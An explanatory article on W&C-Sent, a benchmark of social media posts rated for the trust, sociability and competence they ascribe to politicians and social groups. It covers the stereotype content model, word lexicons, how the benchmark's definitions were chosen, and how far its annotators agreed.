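# Testing whether language models read trust, sociability and competence in text, and using such tests to measure stereotypes

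## What trust, sociability and competence mean in judging people

According to decades of research in social psychology, people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-intentioned and friendly a person or group seems, and competence is how able they seem. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, programs that learn to process and produce text from very large collections of writing, can recognise these judgements in ordinary sentences.

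In a short social media post, the writer asks everyone who believes in a god to leave, because the meeting will now continue "for the grown ups only". In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had paid annotators rate how the post makes religious people seem, on scales from -3 (very low) to +3 (very high). The ratings were -3 for sociability, -3 for competence and 0 for trust. The writer wants believers to leave and likens them to children, but does not accuse them of dishonesty. A zero can mean simply that the text gives no information about the trait, so the trust rating does not mean that the writer presents believers as average in honesty.

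Warmth and Competence Sentences (W&C-Sent) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers that anyone can use to score a model. It contains 1,633 pairs, each made up of a text and a target, the person or group whose traits annotators rate. The reference answers are the averages of those ratings. In 159 of the pairs, about one in ten, the average scores for trust, sociability and competence do not all have the same sign. In one of these, a post says that if there were an "American" Hitler, Donald Trump would probably be that person. Trump's ratings averaged -3 for trust, -3 for sociability and +2 for competence. A single score for how favourable the post is would hide the positive rating for competence.

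### The stereotype content model

The pairing of warmth with competence comes mostly from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in 2002 in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. Stereotypes are the generalised beliefs people have about what members of a social group are like. Fiske and colleagues thought psychologists missed most of the interesting cases by treating prejudice as plain antipathy, as they typically had, following Gordon Allport. On that view, a flattering belief about a group looked like an absence of prejudice. The model starts from the practical need, on meeting a stranger, to know what the stranger intends and then whether the stranger can carry it out. Warmth is a judgement of intent, and competence is a judgement of capability. A group can rate high or low on each, which gives four combinations, and the theory ties each combination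 to its own emotions.

| Warmth | Competence | Example groups | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | one's own group, close allies | pride, admiration |
| High | Low | elderly people, disabled people, housewives | pity, sympathy |
| Low | High | rich people, Asians, Jews, feminists | envy, jealousy |
| Low | Low | welfare recipients, poor people | contempt, disgust, anger, resentment |

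The examples record stereotypes current in the United States around 2000, not what the groups are actually like. On this account, two features of a group's social position predict its stereotype. People credit high-status groups with competence, and they deny warmth to groups they regard as competitors. The mixed combinations also serve the people who hold them. Calling old people kind but incapable keeps them in a subordinate place without open hostility. Describing a successful minority as able but cold explains its success and gives others an excuse to resent it.

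For their first full study, Fiske and colleagues had 73 students and 38 other adults, recruited through the University of Massachusetts, rate 23 groups on five-point scales. The questionnaire asked how American society views each group, and the researchers told participants in the instructions that they were "not interested in your personal beliefs". They wanted to capture beliefs that circulate in a culture, and to make participants less concerned with looking unprejudiced. The scores therefore describe what respondents thought other people believed, which could include stereotypes the respondents themselves rejected.

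By 2007, according to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick's *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, researchers had looked for the pattern in 19 nations and found it in all of them, except that respondents in Asian countries did not rate their own societies' dominant groups especially high. Everywhere, people saw the poor as neither nice nor smart, the rich as smart but not nice, and the old as nice but not smart. The review also gathers evidence that people judge warmth before competence. They recognise words about warmth faster than words about competence. When they see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgments of its trustworthiness match the ones they make without time limits more closely than their judgments of its competence do. Perceived warmth predicts whether people actively help or attack a group, and perceived competence predicts whether they associate with it or neglect it, so older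 people can be both cared for and isolated.

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report that warmth and competence tend to correlate positively when people judge individuals, but often correlate negatively when people judge groups. A correlation measures how far two sets of scores move together, from +1 (they rise in perfect step) through 0 (knowing one doesn't help predict the other) to -1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises). The positive correlation for individuals is an old finding called the halo effect, in which people who decide that someone is good in one way expect that person to be good in others.

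W&C-Sent shows a similar pattern. Using Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of two sets of scores, Ayesh and colleagues found 0.79 between trust and sociability, 0.68 between sociability and competence, and 0.67 between trust and competence. Seven in ten pairs have one of three politicians (Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or Barack Obama) as their target. Fiske and colleagues averaged many people's views of a whole group, whereas each score in the benchmark belongs to one post, and someone attacking a politician will probably criticize them on all three traits. The theory's mixed stereotypes should therefore be harder to find in single posts than in survey averages, and a benchmark made of such posts offers fewer chances to test whether a model can tell the traits apart.

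### Why psychologists split the two dimensions

The 2002 warmth scale consisted of the words "tolerant", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere". Sincerity is about honesty, while good nature is more about getting on with people, and a person can be charming and still lie. The competence scale similarly mixed "intelligent" with "confident" and "competitive".

Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, argued that each dimension has two parts. Good relations with others need friendliness, and they also need fairness and reliability. Getting ahead takes ability, and it takes the drive to use it; to describe a person as capable leaves open whether they want anything. There was also evidence from earlier research, which the paper reviews, that honesty counts for more than friendliness when people evaluate groups. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Abele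 and colleagues reserve "warmth" for the friendly part alone and use "communion" for the whole. In W&C-Sent warmth is the whole, and its parts are trust, which corresponds to their "morality", and sociability.)

To test the scheme, the researchers asked 1,808 people in Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States to rate themselves on 28 adjectives, and kept the 20 that worked best. Friendliness and morality correlated at 0.56, and ability and assertiveness at 0.55. Correlations across the two dimensions were lower, from 0.17 for assertiveness with friendliness to 0.40 for ability with morality. A model with four factors fitted the answers somewhat better than one with two. These were self-ratings, though, and people may well organise their view of themselves differently from their view of others.

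The evidence about others came later, after the proponents of five competing theories had agreed to work towards a common framework, as Abele, Ellemers and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Social World*. Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, reduced the agreed scheme to eight words: warm and friendly, honest and sincere, capable and skilled, confident and determined. They tested it in five studies with nearly 8,000 people in the United States. Some rated social groups, others rated themselves and people they had chosen, and others rated strangers from their Facebook pictures. The four-part model fitted all three kinds of rating better than the two-part one.

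Their economic games show how the four parts differ. In one, the participant has rolled a die and wins $10 on a five or a six, but has not seen the result. The participant can reveal the roll publicly or let another person look in secret and report it, truthfully or not. The other person's perceived friendliness best predicted whether participants let them report the roll. In another game, participants decided whether to take advice from someone who might profit by deceiving them, and perceived morality best predicted their choice. People seem to expect a friendly person to lie for them and an honest person not to lie to them. Perceived ability best predicted how much participants would bet on someone solving a puzzle, and perceived assertiveness best predicted whether they would bet on someone pushing their luck. Each part was the best predictor in its game in at least one of two studies.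 The studies measured what participants said they would do, which is weaker evidence than observing what they do.

The evidence for four separate facets is inconsistent. In the seven studies of *Ability, Assertiveness, Morality, and Friendliness?* (2025), with 4,577 participants, grouping trait words by similarity separated the four facets clearly, but in the factor analyses the four-part model fitted no better than the two-part one. *Testing Competing Models of Social Evaluation*, which includes a reanalysis of Koch and colleagues' data, reports mixed results for two, three and four dimensions, and the number may depend on whom people are judging. Even a good test may therefore not separate trust from sociability.

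Merging sociability and morality into warmth can still give the wrong picture. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked 245 young Italians how most people in their society view Southern Italians. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 4.45 for sociability, 2.72 for morality, 2.87 for assertiveness and 2.16 for ability. When participants described the group in their own words, "warm" and "welcoming" were common, but so was "mafia". Averaging sociability and morality gives a warmth score of about 3.6, which makes Southern Italians look mildly warm and hides the belief that they are dishonest. This was a convenience sample of young adults, so the exact figures should not be generalized far. But the researchers had expected high morality scores, based on earlier studies that measured warmth as a single dimension.

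W&C-Sent adopts only half of the four-part scheme, separating trust from sociability but keeping competence whole. Its guidelines are adapted from Mohammad (2025), in *Words of Warmth*, a list of English words with trait ratings. In those guidelines, competence covers power, dominance and assertiveness as well as ability. This helps explain Trump's +2 for competence in the Hitler post, since comparing him with a dictator implies that he is powerful, whatever it implies about his skill. A model that took "competence" in its everyday sense of being good at one's job could easily miss this.

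### Recognising a judgement, holding a stereotype, winning trust

Someone who tests a language model for "trust" or "competence" could be looking for any of three things, and it is easy to mistake results about one for results about another.

W&C-Sent measures recognition. The researcher writes a prompt, the text a model is given to respond to, that contains the "grown ups" post, the target and a definition of sociability, and asks for a rating. The right answer is -3 because that is how human readers understood the writer's meaning. It doesn't depend on whether the model or the annotators would agree with the writer about religious people. Ayesh and colleagues told the models in their prompts to interpret each text as an average person would. They also fine-tuned BERTweet, a model originally trained on English tweets, which means they trained it further on examples of one task. They used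 60 per cent of their pairs for this training and held back 20 per cent for the test.

To find out whether a model holds a stereotype, a researcher can ask it to describe religious people, or write a story about one, without giving it a post to interpret, and then examine which traits it supplies unprompted. How well the model recognizes traits in posts doesn't show whether it holds the stereotype. It could detect all the contempt for believers in other people's posts and add none of its own, or write insulting descriptions of believers while missing every insinuation in the benchmark. The wording of the question also matters, as the instruction that Fiske and colleagues gave their participants shows. If a researcher asks how Americans view welfare recipients and the model answers "as cold and incapable", it may only be correctly reporting a stereotype that surveys have documented.

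A single score can mix up recognition and stereotyping. For example, a model that associates a group with low competence might read incompetence into a post that contains none. This is a recognition error caused by a stereotype, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish it from errors with other causes. To tell them apart, a researcher needs texts that are alike except for the group they mention.

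Finding out whether people trust a language model requires studying its users. Mohammad lists people's perceptions of artificial agents among the possible uses of his word list, separately from research on public discourse about social groups. In a study of those perceptions, users judge the chatbot, so ratings of posts about politicians and believers cannot replace users' own judgments.

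## Choosing the definitions, the texts and the targets

A researcher testing whether a model reads trust or competence in text needs human ratings to compare it with, and must choose whether people will rate words or sentences. Rating words takes less work, because people need to rate each word only once and the researcher can then count it wherever it appears. Sentences need more ratings because the rating of one sentence is little help in predicting the rating of another.

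### Rating words

Words of Warmth, the word list whose guidelines Ayesh and colleagues adapted for W&C-Sent, is the largest attempt to rate words for trust and sociability. Mohammad started with about 44,000 English words already rated for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and removed those closest to neutral, leaving 26,188. Annotators on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated the feeling people often associate with each word on a seven-point scale from very untrustworthy (-3) to very trustworthy (+3). A separate questionnaire covered sociability in the same way. Mohammad instructed annotators to think of each word's usual meaning and to answer for most English speakers rather than themselves. Each word received an average of 11.4 ratings for trust and 7.9 for sociability, and its score on each dimension is the mean of those ratings.

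About 2 per cent of the questions were controls with answers fixed in advance. On half of these, a wrong answer brought up a correction, so that people who had misunderstood the task would find out early. The other half gave no feedback, in case annotators were sharing the answers. If someone's accuracy on the controls fell below 80 per cent, Mohammad paid them but discarded all their ratings.

Mohammad used split-half reliability to estimate whether a different group of annotators would have produced similar scores. The method divides each word's ratings at random into two halves, computes a score from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Random answers would give a correlation of about 0, and perfectly consistent answers would give 1. Averaged over 1,000 splits, the rank correlations were very high, at 0.94 for trust and 0.97 for sociability. The range of the vocabulary raises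 the correlations, since two groups of people can more easily agree on an order when the list runs from "consoler" to "stalker".

Mohammad did not ask anyone to rate warmth itself. A word's warmth score is whichever of its trust and sociability scores lies further from zero:

W = T if |T| > |S|, and otherwise W = S

| Word | Sociability (S) | Trust (T) | Warmth by the rule (W) | Plain average of S and T |
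|---|---|---|---|---|
| uplifting | 3.00 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 1.8 |
| birdbrain | -1.71 | -2.62 | -2.62 | -2.2 |
| epidemiologist | -0.71 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 0.8 |
| bacteria | -2.11 | -0.36 | -2.11 | -1.2 |

The reason for this rule is that we can find someone warm because they are honest or because they are kind, and don't require both. Averaging would lower the warmth score of "uplifting" because the word has little to do with honesty. But the rule discards the weaker score even when it has the opposite sign, so "epidemiologist" counts as decidedly warm although annotators found it slightly unsociable. For the Southern Italians in Caldera and Mosso's survey, the rule would hide the distrust even more completely than averaging does. A small change in one score can also switch a word from cold to warm. A word with a trust score of 1.0 and a sociability score of -1.1 counts as cold, but if its sociability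 score rises to -0.9, it counts as warm. Mohammad publishes the separate scores, so nobody has to use the combined one. Ayesh and colleagues kept trust and sociability separate.

Mohammad took the competence scores from an earlier resource, the *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025), rather than from a new questionnaire. The lexicon has human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for more than 55,000 words and phrases, and treats dominance as another name for competence. W&C-Sent therefore equates the two as well.

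### What word scores lose

Word lists are better suited to tracking emotion across many texts than to judging a single one. In *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) say that a trained model will judge the anger in a single utterance more accurately, but that counting angry words is a valid way to follow anger on Twitter over a decade. They cite earlier work in which emotion trends in social media posts, computed from word lists, correlated above 0.9 with the true trends. Many of the errors cancel out over thousands of posts but not within one, and Mohammad warns users not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words.

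Negation is the simplest source of error. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, tested several methods on sentences like "These people are always friendly" and "These people are never friendly". One method represented each sentence as the average of its words' vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from the contexts each word appears in. Its best version classified 92.3 per cent of the "always" sentences correctly, but only 7.7 per cent of the "never" sentences. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the method gave the same answer to both sentences in each pair. A method that encoded the whole sentence at once classified 97.9 per cent of the "always" sentences and 95.8 per cent of the "never" sentences correctly.

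Fraser and colleagues also give examples of the errors a program makes when it looks words up in a list. The sentence "They are poorly educated and prone to criminal behavior" gets a positive competence score because it contains "educated". A description of a man who "looks like an evil scientist" gets a positive warmth score because the list counts "like" as a sociable word.

Mockery is harder still, as in a W&C-Sent post that calls Donald Trump's presidential dreams "about as real as" Kim Jong-un's unicorns. Every annotator gave it -3 for competence, though none of its words means "incapable". Another post reads "We need Obama out and @realDonaldTrump in the White House ASAP." A word list gives the whole post one score, although the writer clearly has opposite opinions of the two men.

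Longer lists do not solve these problems. *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021) describes one way to make them. The starting list of trait words from the psychological literature covered about 20 per cent of the words Americans used to describe social groups freely. Expanding it automatically with WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms, antonyms and other related words, raised coverage above 80 per cent. Scores from the longer list predicted people's ratings of the same groups on ordinary scales. Mohammad objects that near-synonyms can differ a good deal in warmth, as "slender" and "skinny" or "slip" and "fault" do.

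Fraser and colleagues gave the expanded list a harder test, using about 54 sentences for each of 22 groups, which crowd workers had written to express stereotypes. They removed the group's name and checked whether each method gave the group the combination of high or low warmth and competence that earlier surveys would predict. The word list did so for 10 groups (45 per cent) and their own sentence model for 18 (82 per cent). Around 60 per cent of the sentences contained no warmth word from the list, and 63 per cent contained no competence word. So a list can cover most of the words people use to describe a group and still miss most sentences about it. The survey results are a rough standard, since some concerned slightly different groups ("men" where the crowd workers had written about a "gentleman"), but both methods faced the same mismatches. According to Mohammad, Fraser and colleagues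 again found in *How does stereotype content differ across data sources?* (2024) that the expanded list did not capture warmth and competence effectively.

Fraser and colleagues' sentence model also had a weakness, because they had trained it on artificial sentences, made by putting adjectives from a word list into templates such as "These people are always ___". Testing how well any model reads the sentences people actually write requires a set of those sentences with human ratings. Ayesh and colleagues present W&C-Sent as the first such set.

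### From topics to people

Most of the posts come from SemEval-2016, a set of social media posts that other researchers had labelled for stance, meaning whether a text is for, against or neutral towards its target. This was a sensible source because a clear stance on someone often suggests what the writer thinks of them. But only two of the six original targets, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, were people. The others were atheism, feminism, climate change and abortion, and it makes little sense to rate these for traits such as sincerity.

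Ayesh and colleagues kept the posts on these topics that referred to people and assigned each a target group by hand. They dropped a Bible verse about dwelling "in a peaceful habitation" from the atheism set and a complaint about living in a pub from the abortion set. Women are the target of 106 posts from the abortion set and 151 from the feminism set. The target is religious people in 89 posts about atheism and nonreligious people in 33, and environmentalists in 35 posts about climate change.

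Barack Obama was not a target in the original set. When a post about Clinton or Trump also mentioned him, the researchers made a second pair from the same text with Obama as the target. One example is the post about getting him out of the White House, which had the original label "in favour" because its target was Trump. With Obama as the target, annotators found moderate distrust, moderate incompetence and slight unsociability. Using two targets for the same post is useful because a model that responds only to the post's general tone cannot get both right.

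The remaining 151 sentences come from ABCDE, a collection described by Wahle and colleagues that holds over 400 million texts from Twitter, Reddit, blogs, books and AI systems. Ayesh and colleagues searched it for keywords such as "feminist", "Bible", "Benghazi" and "global warming". Of the 151 sentences, 108 were about Trump and only 32 were about any of the four groups, so this second source added less material about groups than it could have.

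| Target | From SemEval-2016 | From ABCDE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 610 | 7 | 617 |
| Donald Trump | 301 | 108 | 409 |
| Women | 292 | 21 | 313 |
| Barack Obama | 109 | 4 | 113 |
| Religious people | 98 | 7 | 105 |
| Environmentalists | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Nonreligious people | 35 | 1 | 36 |
| All targets | 1,482 | 151 | 1,633 |

Seven in ten pairs are about politicians, which leaves only 494 for the four groups and seriously limits the benchmark's use for studying stereotypes. A model could score well mainly by reading arguments about the 2016 American election correctly, because the smaller groups hardly affect the result. The fifth of the data held back for testing would include about seven pairs on nonreligious people, too few to judge how well a model reads attitudes towards them.

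Women are the only group with a few hundred pairs, and even there it isn't always clear that the post is about the group. In one worked example in the annotators' guidelines, a man praises his wife, a nurse, as the most caring person he has ever met. The target is women, and the guidelines suggest +3 on all three traits, on the grounds that he presents her as a representative example. He doesn't obviously do so, since a man can admire his wife and still think poorly of women in general. In another example, someone complains that a stepsister has left her boyfriend, and adds "women suck". That is a generalisation about women, which is much closer to what psychologists mean by a stereotype. If annotators followed the guidelines, the 313 pairs for women contain both kinds of post under one label.

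### Whose judgement the ratings record

Annotators had to rate the trust, sociability or competence that the post's author seemed to see in the target. The guidelines include several reminders that annotators should set aside their own political views, so a Clinton supporter and a Clinton critic should give the same rating to a post accusing her of lying and hiding her emails.

This differs from the surveys behind the stereotype content model, where participants reported how society views a group, and from Words of Warmth, where annotators gave the answer they thought most English speakers would give. Those questions have roughly one answer for each group or word in a given culture, but in W&C-Sent two posts about the same group can have opposite correct answers. The benchmark's average score for women therefore describes the posts that the researchers happened to collect, not how Americans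 see women.

Working out what an author thinks can take more interpretation than the guidelines indicate. In another of their examples, the writer recalls being 16 and sending her best friend a song every day, with a paragraph about how much the friend meant to her, then lying in bed thinking "no i'm not gay this is just what girls do". The joke is surely that the writer was wrong about herself. The guidelines suggest +3 for both trust and sociability, based on a literal reading of the line as a statement that women are naturally caring.

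Other posts show dislike without giving a reason. The guidelines reserve 0 for traits that a post doesn't express, and the post about getting Obama out of the White House doesn't mention his honesty. Annotators still found moderate distrust in it. They may well be right about the writer, since people who want a president gone as soon as possible rarely think he is honest. But the trust score in such cases is mostly inferred from the writer's stance, and a model could match it without detecting any judgement about honesty.

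The line between trust and sociability is also less clear than in the theory. The guidelines define trust as the moral side of a person and sociability as their effect on other people and on society. They count kindness as part of trust, with "affectionate" as an example of a high-trust word, and list "theft" and "abduct" under low sociability. Most people would probably put affection with friendliness and theft with dishonesty. Listing "theft" under sociability can be justified because stealing harms others, but the same reasoning would put lying there too. Some of the 0.79 correlation between trust and sociability in the benchmark may come from these definitions and not from the posts.

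### Is a dictator competent?

The most disputable choice in the benchmark is its definition of competence, which includes power and dominance as well as ability. The guidelines' examples of high-competence words include "hitman", "viper" and "impunity" as well as "entrepreneurship" and "superman". The low-competence examples include "bedridden" and "underfed" as well as "talentless". Annotators are told in a note to take competence literally, so a villain or a dictator can be as competent as a chief executive.

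A measure is valid if its scores reflect the quality it is named after. The +2 for competence in the post that likens Trump to Hitler shows why this can be difficult. Someone who saw that score without the guidelines would naturally think the writer credits Trump with ability, but the score doesn't justify that conclusion.

There is still a good case for the broad definition. If what matters about strangers is whether they can carry out their intentions, an able person with no power may be less of a threat than a mediocre person with an army. The 2002 competence scale also measured more than ability. The definition has a long history outside social psychology too, where studies of word meaning have repeatedly found that dominance is one of the main dimensions of meaning, along with valence and arousal. Ayesh and colleagues adopted this definition, which made their scores comparable with existing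 ratings of tens of thousands of words.

The literal reading also helps keep moral disapproval out of the competence score. One post calls Clinton "a lying, conniving, murderous, cheat". Annotators gave it -3 for trust, -3 for sociability and +1 for competence. Without the instruction about villains, many of them would probably have scored her low on competence too, and the benchmark would have lost some of the few posts that test whether a model can tell the traits apart.

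However, power and ability are different things, and the sources that W&C-Sent builds on often treat them separately. Perceived ability and assertiveness predicted different choices in Koch and colleagues' games. Abele and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the two, so differences in one account for only about 30 per cent of the differences in the other. Nicolas and Bai list "powerful" and "powerless" under a separate heading for status, with "wealthy" and "poor", rather than in either category.

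According to the stereotype content model, status causes stereotypes of competence. To test that claim, a researcher has to measure power and ability separately. If the competence score includes power, powerful groups will score higher on it whether or not anyone thinks they are capable.

The word ratings have the same ambiguity. *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, the web page that catalogues Mohammad's word lists, describes a single scale that runs from powerful to weak and from competent to incompetent. *Ousiometrics* (2021) maps about 20,000 of the rated words by valence and dominance, and the words along the high-dominance edge run from "weaponry" through "president" to "success". Power describes what those words share better than competence does, and the paper proposes replacing valence, arousal and dominance with power, danger and structure as the main dimensions of meaning.

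The guidelines don't apply the definition consistently either. In one example, a child compares a cat's stubbornness to Donald Trump's. The guidelines suggest a competence score of -1, because a good leader should be willing to change his mind, but also accept 0. Here competence again means good judgement, although stubbornness is a kind of assertiveness and one might therefore expect a positive score. For a post about Clinton hiding emails, the suggested score is +2, based on the planning that deception takes rather than on whether a good leader would deceive people. An annotator who had studied both examples might still not know how to score the next post, so it's not surprising that annotators agreed less about competence than about the other two traits.

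This may not matter much for the politicians, since few readers doubt that a president or a presidential candidate has some power. It matters more for groups that lack it. In one post in the benchmark, the writer says that women are "51% of the population and only 17% of Congress" and calls this a war on women. The writer is complaining that women have too little power and shows no doubt about their ability. The definition counts being controlled by outside forces as incompetence, so an annotator could justify a negative score. But the worked example about paid maternity leave treats statements about policy as neutral, which supports a score of 0. If annotators choose the negative score, the data will not distinguish a feminist's complaint from an insult to women's intelligence.

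Mohammad ran into a similar problem with word scores. Posts mentioning doctors scored lower on competence than posts mentioning nurses, apparently because people often write about doctors when they can't get to see one. Researchers interested in ability could have people rate the same posts twice, once for how capable and skilled the target seems and once for how powerful. If the two sets of ratings were nearly identical, the broad definition would do little harm. Abele and colleagues' results make that seem unlikely, although they come from self-ratings and concern assertiveness, which isn't quite the same as power.

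## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement

Ayesh and colleagues collected the ratings for W&C-Sent from 210 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. Annotators saw a post and its target and chose one of seven labels, such as "moderate distrust". Between four and seven people rated each pair on each trait. Annotators earned $16 to $22 an hour.

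Each trait had its own questionnaire, and mostly different people filled them in. The researchers received 78 contributions for trust, 75 for sociability and 70 for competence. They separated the traits to make the task easier, but this also guards against the halo effect, where someone who has just rated a politician dishonest may then rate her unfriendly out of habit. The correlation of 0.79 between trust and sociability is therefore very unlikely to come from annotators repeating their own answers. But researchers cannot use these data to test whether a person who reads distrust into a post also reads incompetence into it.

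The researchers screened annotators before and during the task. They accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent on earlier Prolific work and at least 500 approved submissions (later 2,000). They placed attention checks among the posts, with instructions to choose a particular score. They also labelled 229 sentences themselves, all of which they thought unambiguous, and gave each annotator a random selection of these. If someone got more than 20 per cent of their selection wrong, the researchers reviewed all of that person's work and usually discarded it.

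These control sentences remove careless annotators, but they may also remove careful ones who read a post differently from the researchers. Some of the worked examples in the guidelines have debatable answers, like the +3 for trust in the post about sending songs to a friend. If any of the 229 sentences have similarly debatable answers, part of the agreement in the final data comes from the screening.

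A newer worry is that annotators may have a chatbot do the rating, which would spoil the ratings as a human standard for judging language models. Attention checks would not catch this, because a chatbot can follow an instruction to choose +3. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 people and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Prolific therefore looks like the better choice, but screening its annotators by approval rate may not exclude the remaining cases. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that such submissions are rare but routinely approved. Choosing one of seven labels takes little effort, so annotators were probably less tempted to use a chatbot here than in a survey that asks for written answers.

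### Who the annotators were

Of the 210 annotators, 102 were born in the United States and 78 in the United Kingdom. About 73 per cent were White, 9 per cent Asian and 8 per cent Black. Men slightly outnumbered women, 72 per cent of the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half had already taken part in over 2,000 Prolific studies. Ayesh and colleagues offer the ratings as a baseline for English-speaking populations and don't claim that the ratings cover every way of reading the posts.

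A pool this small cannot show how minorities within it read the posts. The 16 Black annotators were spread over three questionnaires, so five or six rated each trait. Many of the British annotators read jokes about an American election, and some may not have recognised that a jibe about "sniper fire" referred to a story Hillary Clinton told about visiting Bosnia.

None of the seven targets is a racial group, however, so the annotators' politics and religion probably matter more for these posts than their ethnicity. The published breakdown covers neither, so nobody can check whether Clinton's supporters and critics gave her the same ratings, as the guidelines require. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) describes the annotators of another dataset, of offensive posts, as 82 per cent White, 63 per cent liberal and 20 per cent conservative. It also cites later research in which annotators' identities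 and beliefs were closely related to how toxic they found a text. The annotators of W&C-Sent may also be mostly liberal. Such gaps are common. Of the four datasets whose annotator characteristics *Who and What?* (2026) lists, only two include politics.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Ayesh and colleagues report two measures of agreement, split-half reliability and Krippendorff's alpha. In an invented example that illustrates both, four annotators, A to D, rate the trust expressed in four posts.

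| Post | A | B | C | D | Average of A and B | Average of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -3 | -3 | -1 | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| 2 | -2 | 0 | -2 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +3 |

Split-half reliability compares the averages in the last two columns, whose correlation is 0.82. Ayesh and colleagues averaged such correlations over 1,000 random splits, as Mohammad did for his word list.

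Krippendorff's alpha is about single ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − D₀ / Dₑ

For ratings on a scale with equal steps, D₀ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same post. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever posts they belong to. In the example, D₀ is 2.33 and Dₑ is 7.2, so alpha is 1 − 2.33/7.2, or 0.68. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same post are, on average, no closer than two ratings picked at random.

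Squaring makes a two-step gap count four times as much as a one-step gap. Researchers can also compute alpha so that all disagreements count equally. In one of Krippendorff's examples, this gives 0.74, while squaring the differences gives 0.85 for the same ratings because many of the disagreements are small. Alpha also works with missing ratings, so it suits a dataset in which different people rated different posts.

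The split-half figure is usually higher because averages are steadier than single ratings. A standard result, the Spearman-Brown formula, connects the two. If single ratings have reliability α, the average of k ratings has reliability

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With two ratings in each half and an alpha of 0.68, the formula gives 0.81, close to the 0.82 in the example.

### How far the annotators agreed

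| Trait | Split-half reliability | Krippendorff's alpha | Two annotators give the same coarse label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.76 | 0.60 | 62.8% |
| Sociability | 0.68 | 0.50 | 62.8% |
| Competence | 0.56 | 0.30 | 52.2% |

Ayesh and colleagues call the split-half figures relatively high and consider the alphas normal for a subjective task. By the usual convention in the social sciences, data with an alpha of 0.80 or more are reliable, and an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. The alphas for all three traits are below 0.667. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package for computing the measure, uses a more lenient scale, on which agreement is "moderate" for trust and sociability and "fair" for competence. It adds that the right threshold may depend on the context.

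Politeness ratings are a useful comparison because they also depend on impressions. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people rated the politeness of emails on a five-point scale, with an alpha of 0.43. In W&C-Sent, agreement is clearly higher than this for trust and clearly lower for competence. The inconsistent guidelines for competence are one likely reason for the lower agreement.

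The conventional thresholds are a little too strict for this benchmark, however, because its reference answers are averages of four to seven ratings. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which measures how consistently people grade answers, single grades had an alpha of 0.571, but the panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802. The split-half figures for W&C-Sent also understate the reliability of the final scores, because each half contains only half of the ratings. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 to them gives reliabilities for the full averages of about 0.86 for trust, 0.81 for sociability and 0.72 for competence. The trust scores are therefore fairly reliable, but the competence scores are noisy enough to limit how closely any model could match them.

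The split-half reliabilities and the alphas describe nearly the same amount of disagreement, so the higher split-half figures are not independent evidence that the ratings are better than the alphas suggest. With two or three ratings in each half, an alpha of 0.60 implies a split-half reliability between 0.75 and 0.82, and an alpha of 0.30 implies one between 0.46 and 0.56. The reported reliabilities, 0.76 and 0.56, are within those ranges.

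For the last column of the table, Ayesh and colleagues reduced the seven-point scale to low, neutral and high, and calculated how often two annotators of the same pair gave the same label. They write that agreement "increases substantially" on these coarse labels, but they are comparing a percentage with alphas, which correct for chance. Two people labelling at random would agree 33 per cent of the time if the three labels were equally common, and more often if they were not. For competence, two annotators gave different labels almost as often as they gave the same one.

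Complete agreement was rare. Rating 1,633 pairs on three traits produced 4,899 sets of ratings, and every annotator chose the same point on the seven-point scale in 143 of them (3 per cent). Of these, 94 concerned trust, 31 sociability and 18 competence. In 1,316 sets (26.9 per cent), the annotators at least gave the same coarse label, usually a negative one.

Annotators can agree on a trait rating even when the post contains no information about that trait. In one post, the writer hates Clinton and Obama and wants sharks to tear them apart. Every annotator gave Obama -3 for sociability, although the writer never mentions how he treats other people. The annotators agreed about the hatred and had no other way to record it on the scale.

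### Less agreement about groups

Ayesh and colleagues also computed alpha separately for each target.

| Target | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.67 | about 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.61 | about 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Barack Obama | 0.50 | 0.48 | below 0.32 |
| Women, religious people, nonreligious people, environmentalists | 0.41 or less | 0.41 or less | below 0.32 |

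Several of the figures for groups are below 0.30. Split-half reliability shows a similar pattern, with only trust in Trump above 0.8. Ayesh and colleagues suggest that annotators share a clearer picture of a famous individual than of a large, varied group. That is plausible, and annotators of the posts about women often also had to decide whether the writer meant women in general.

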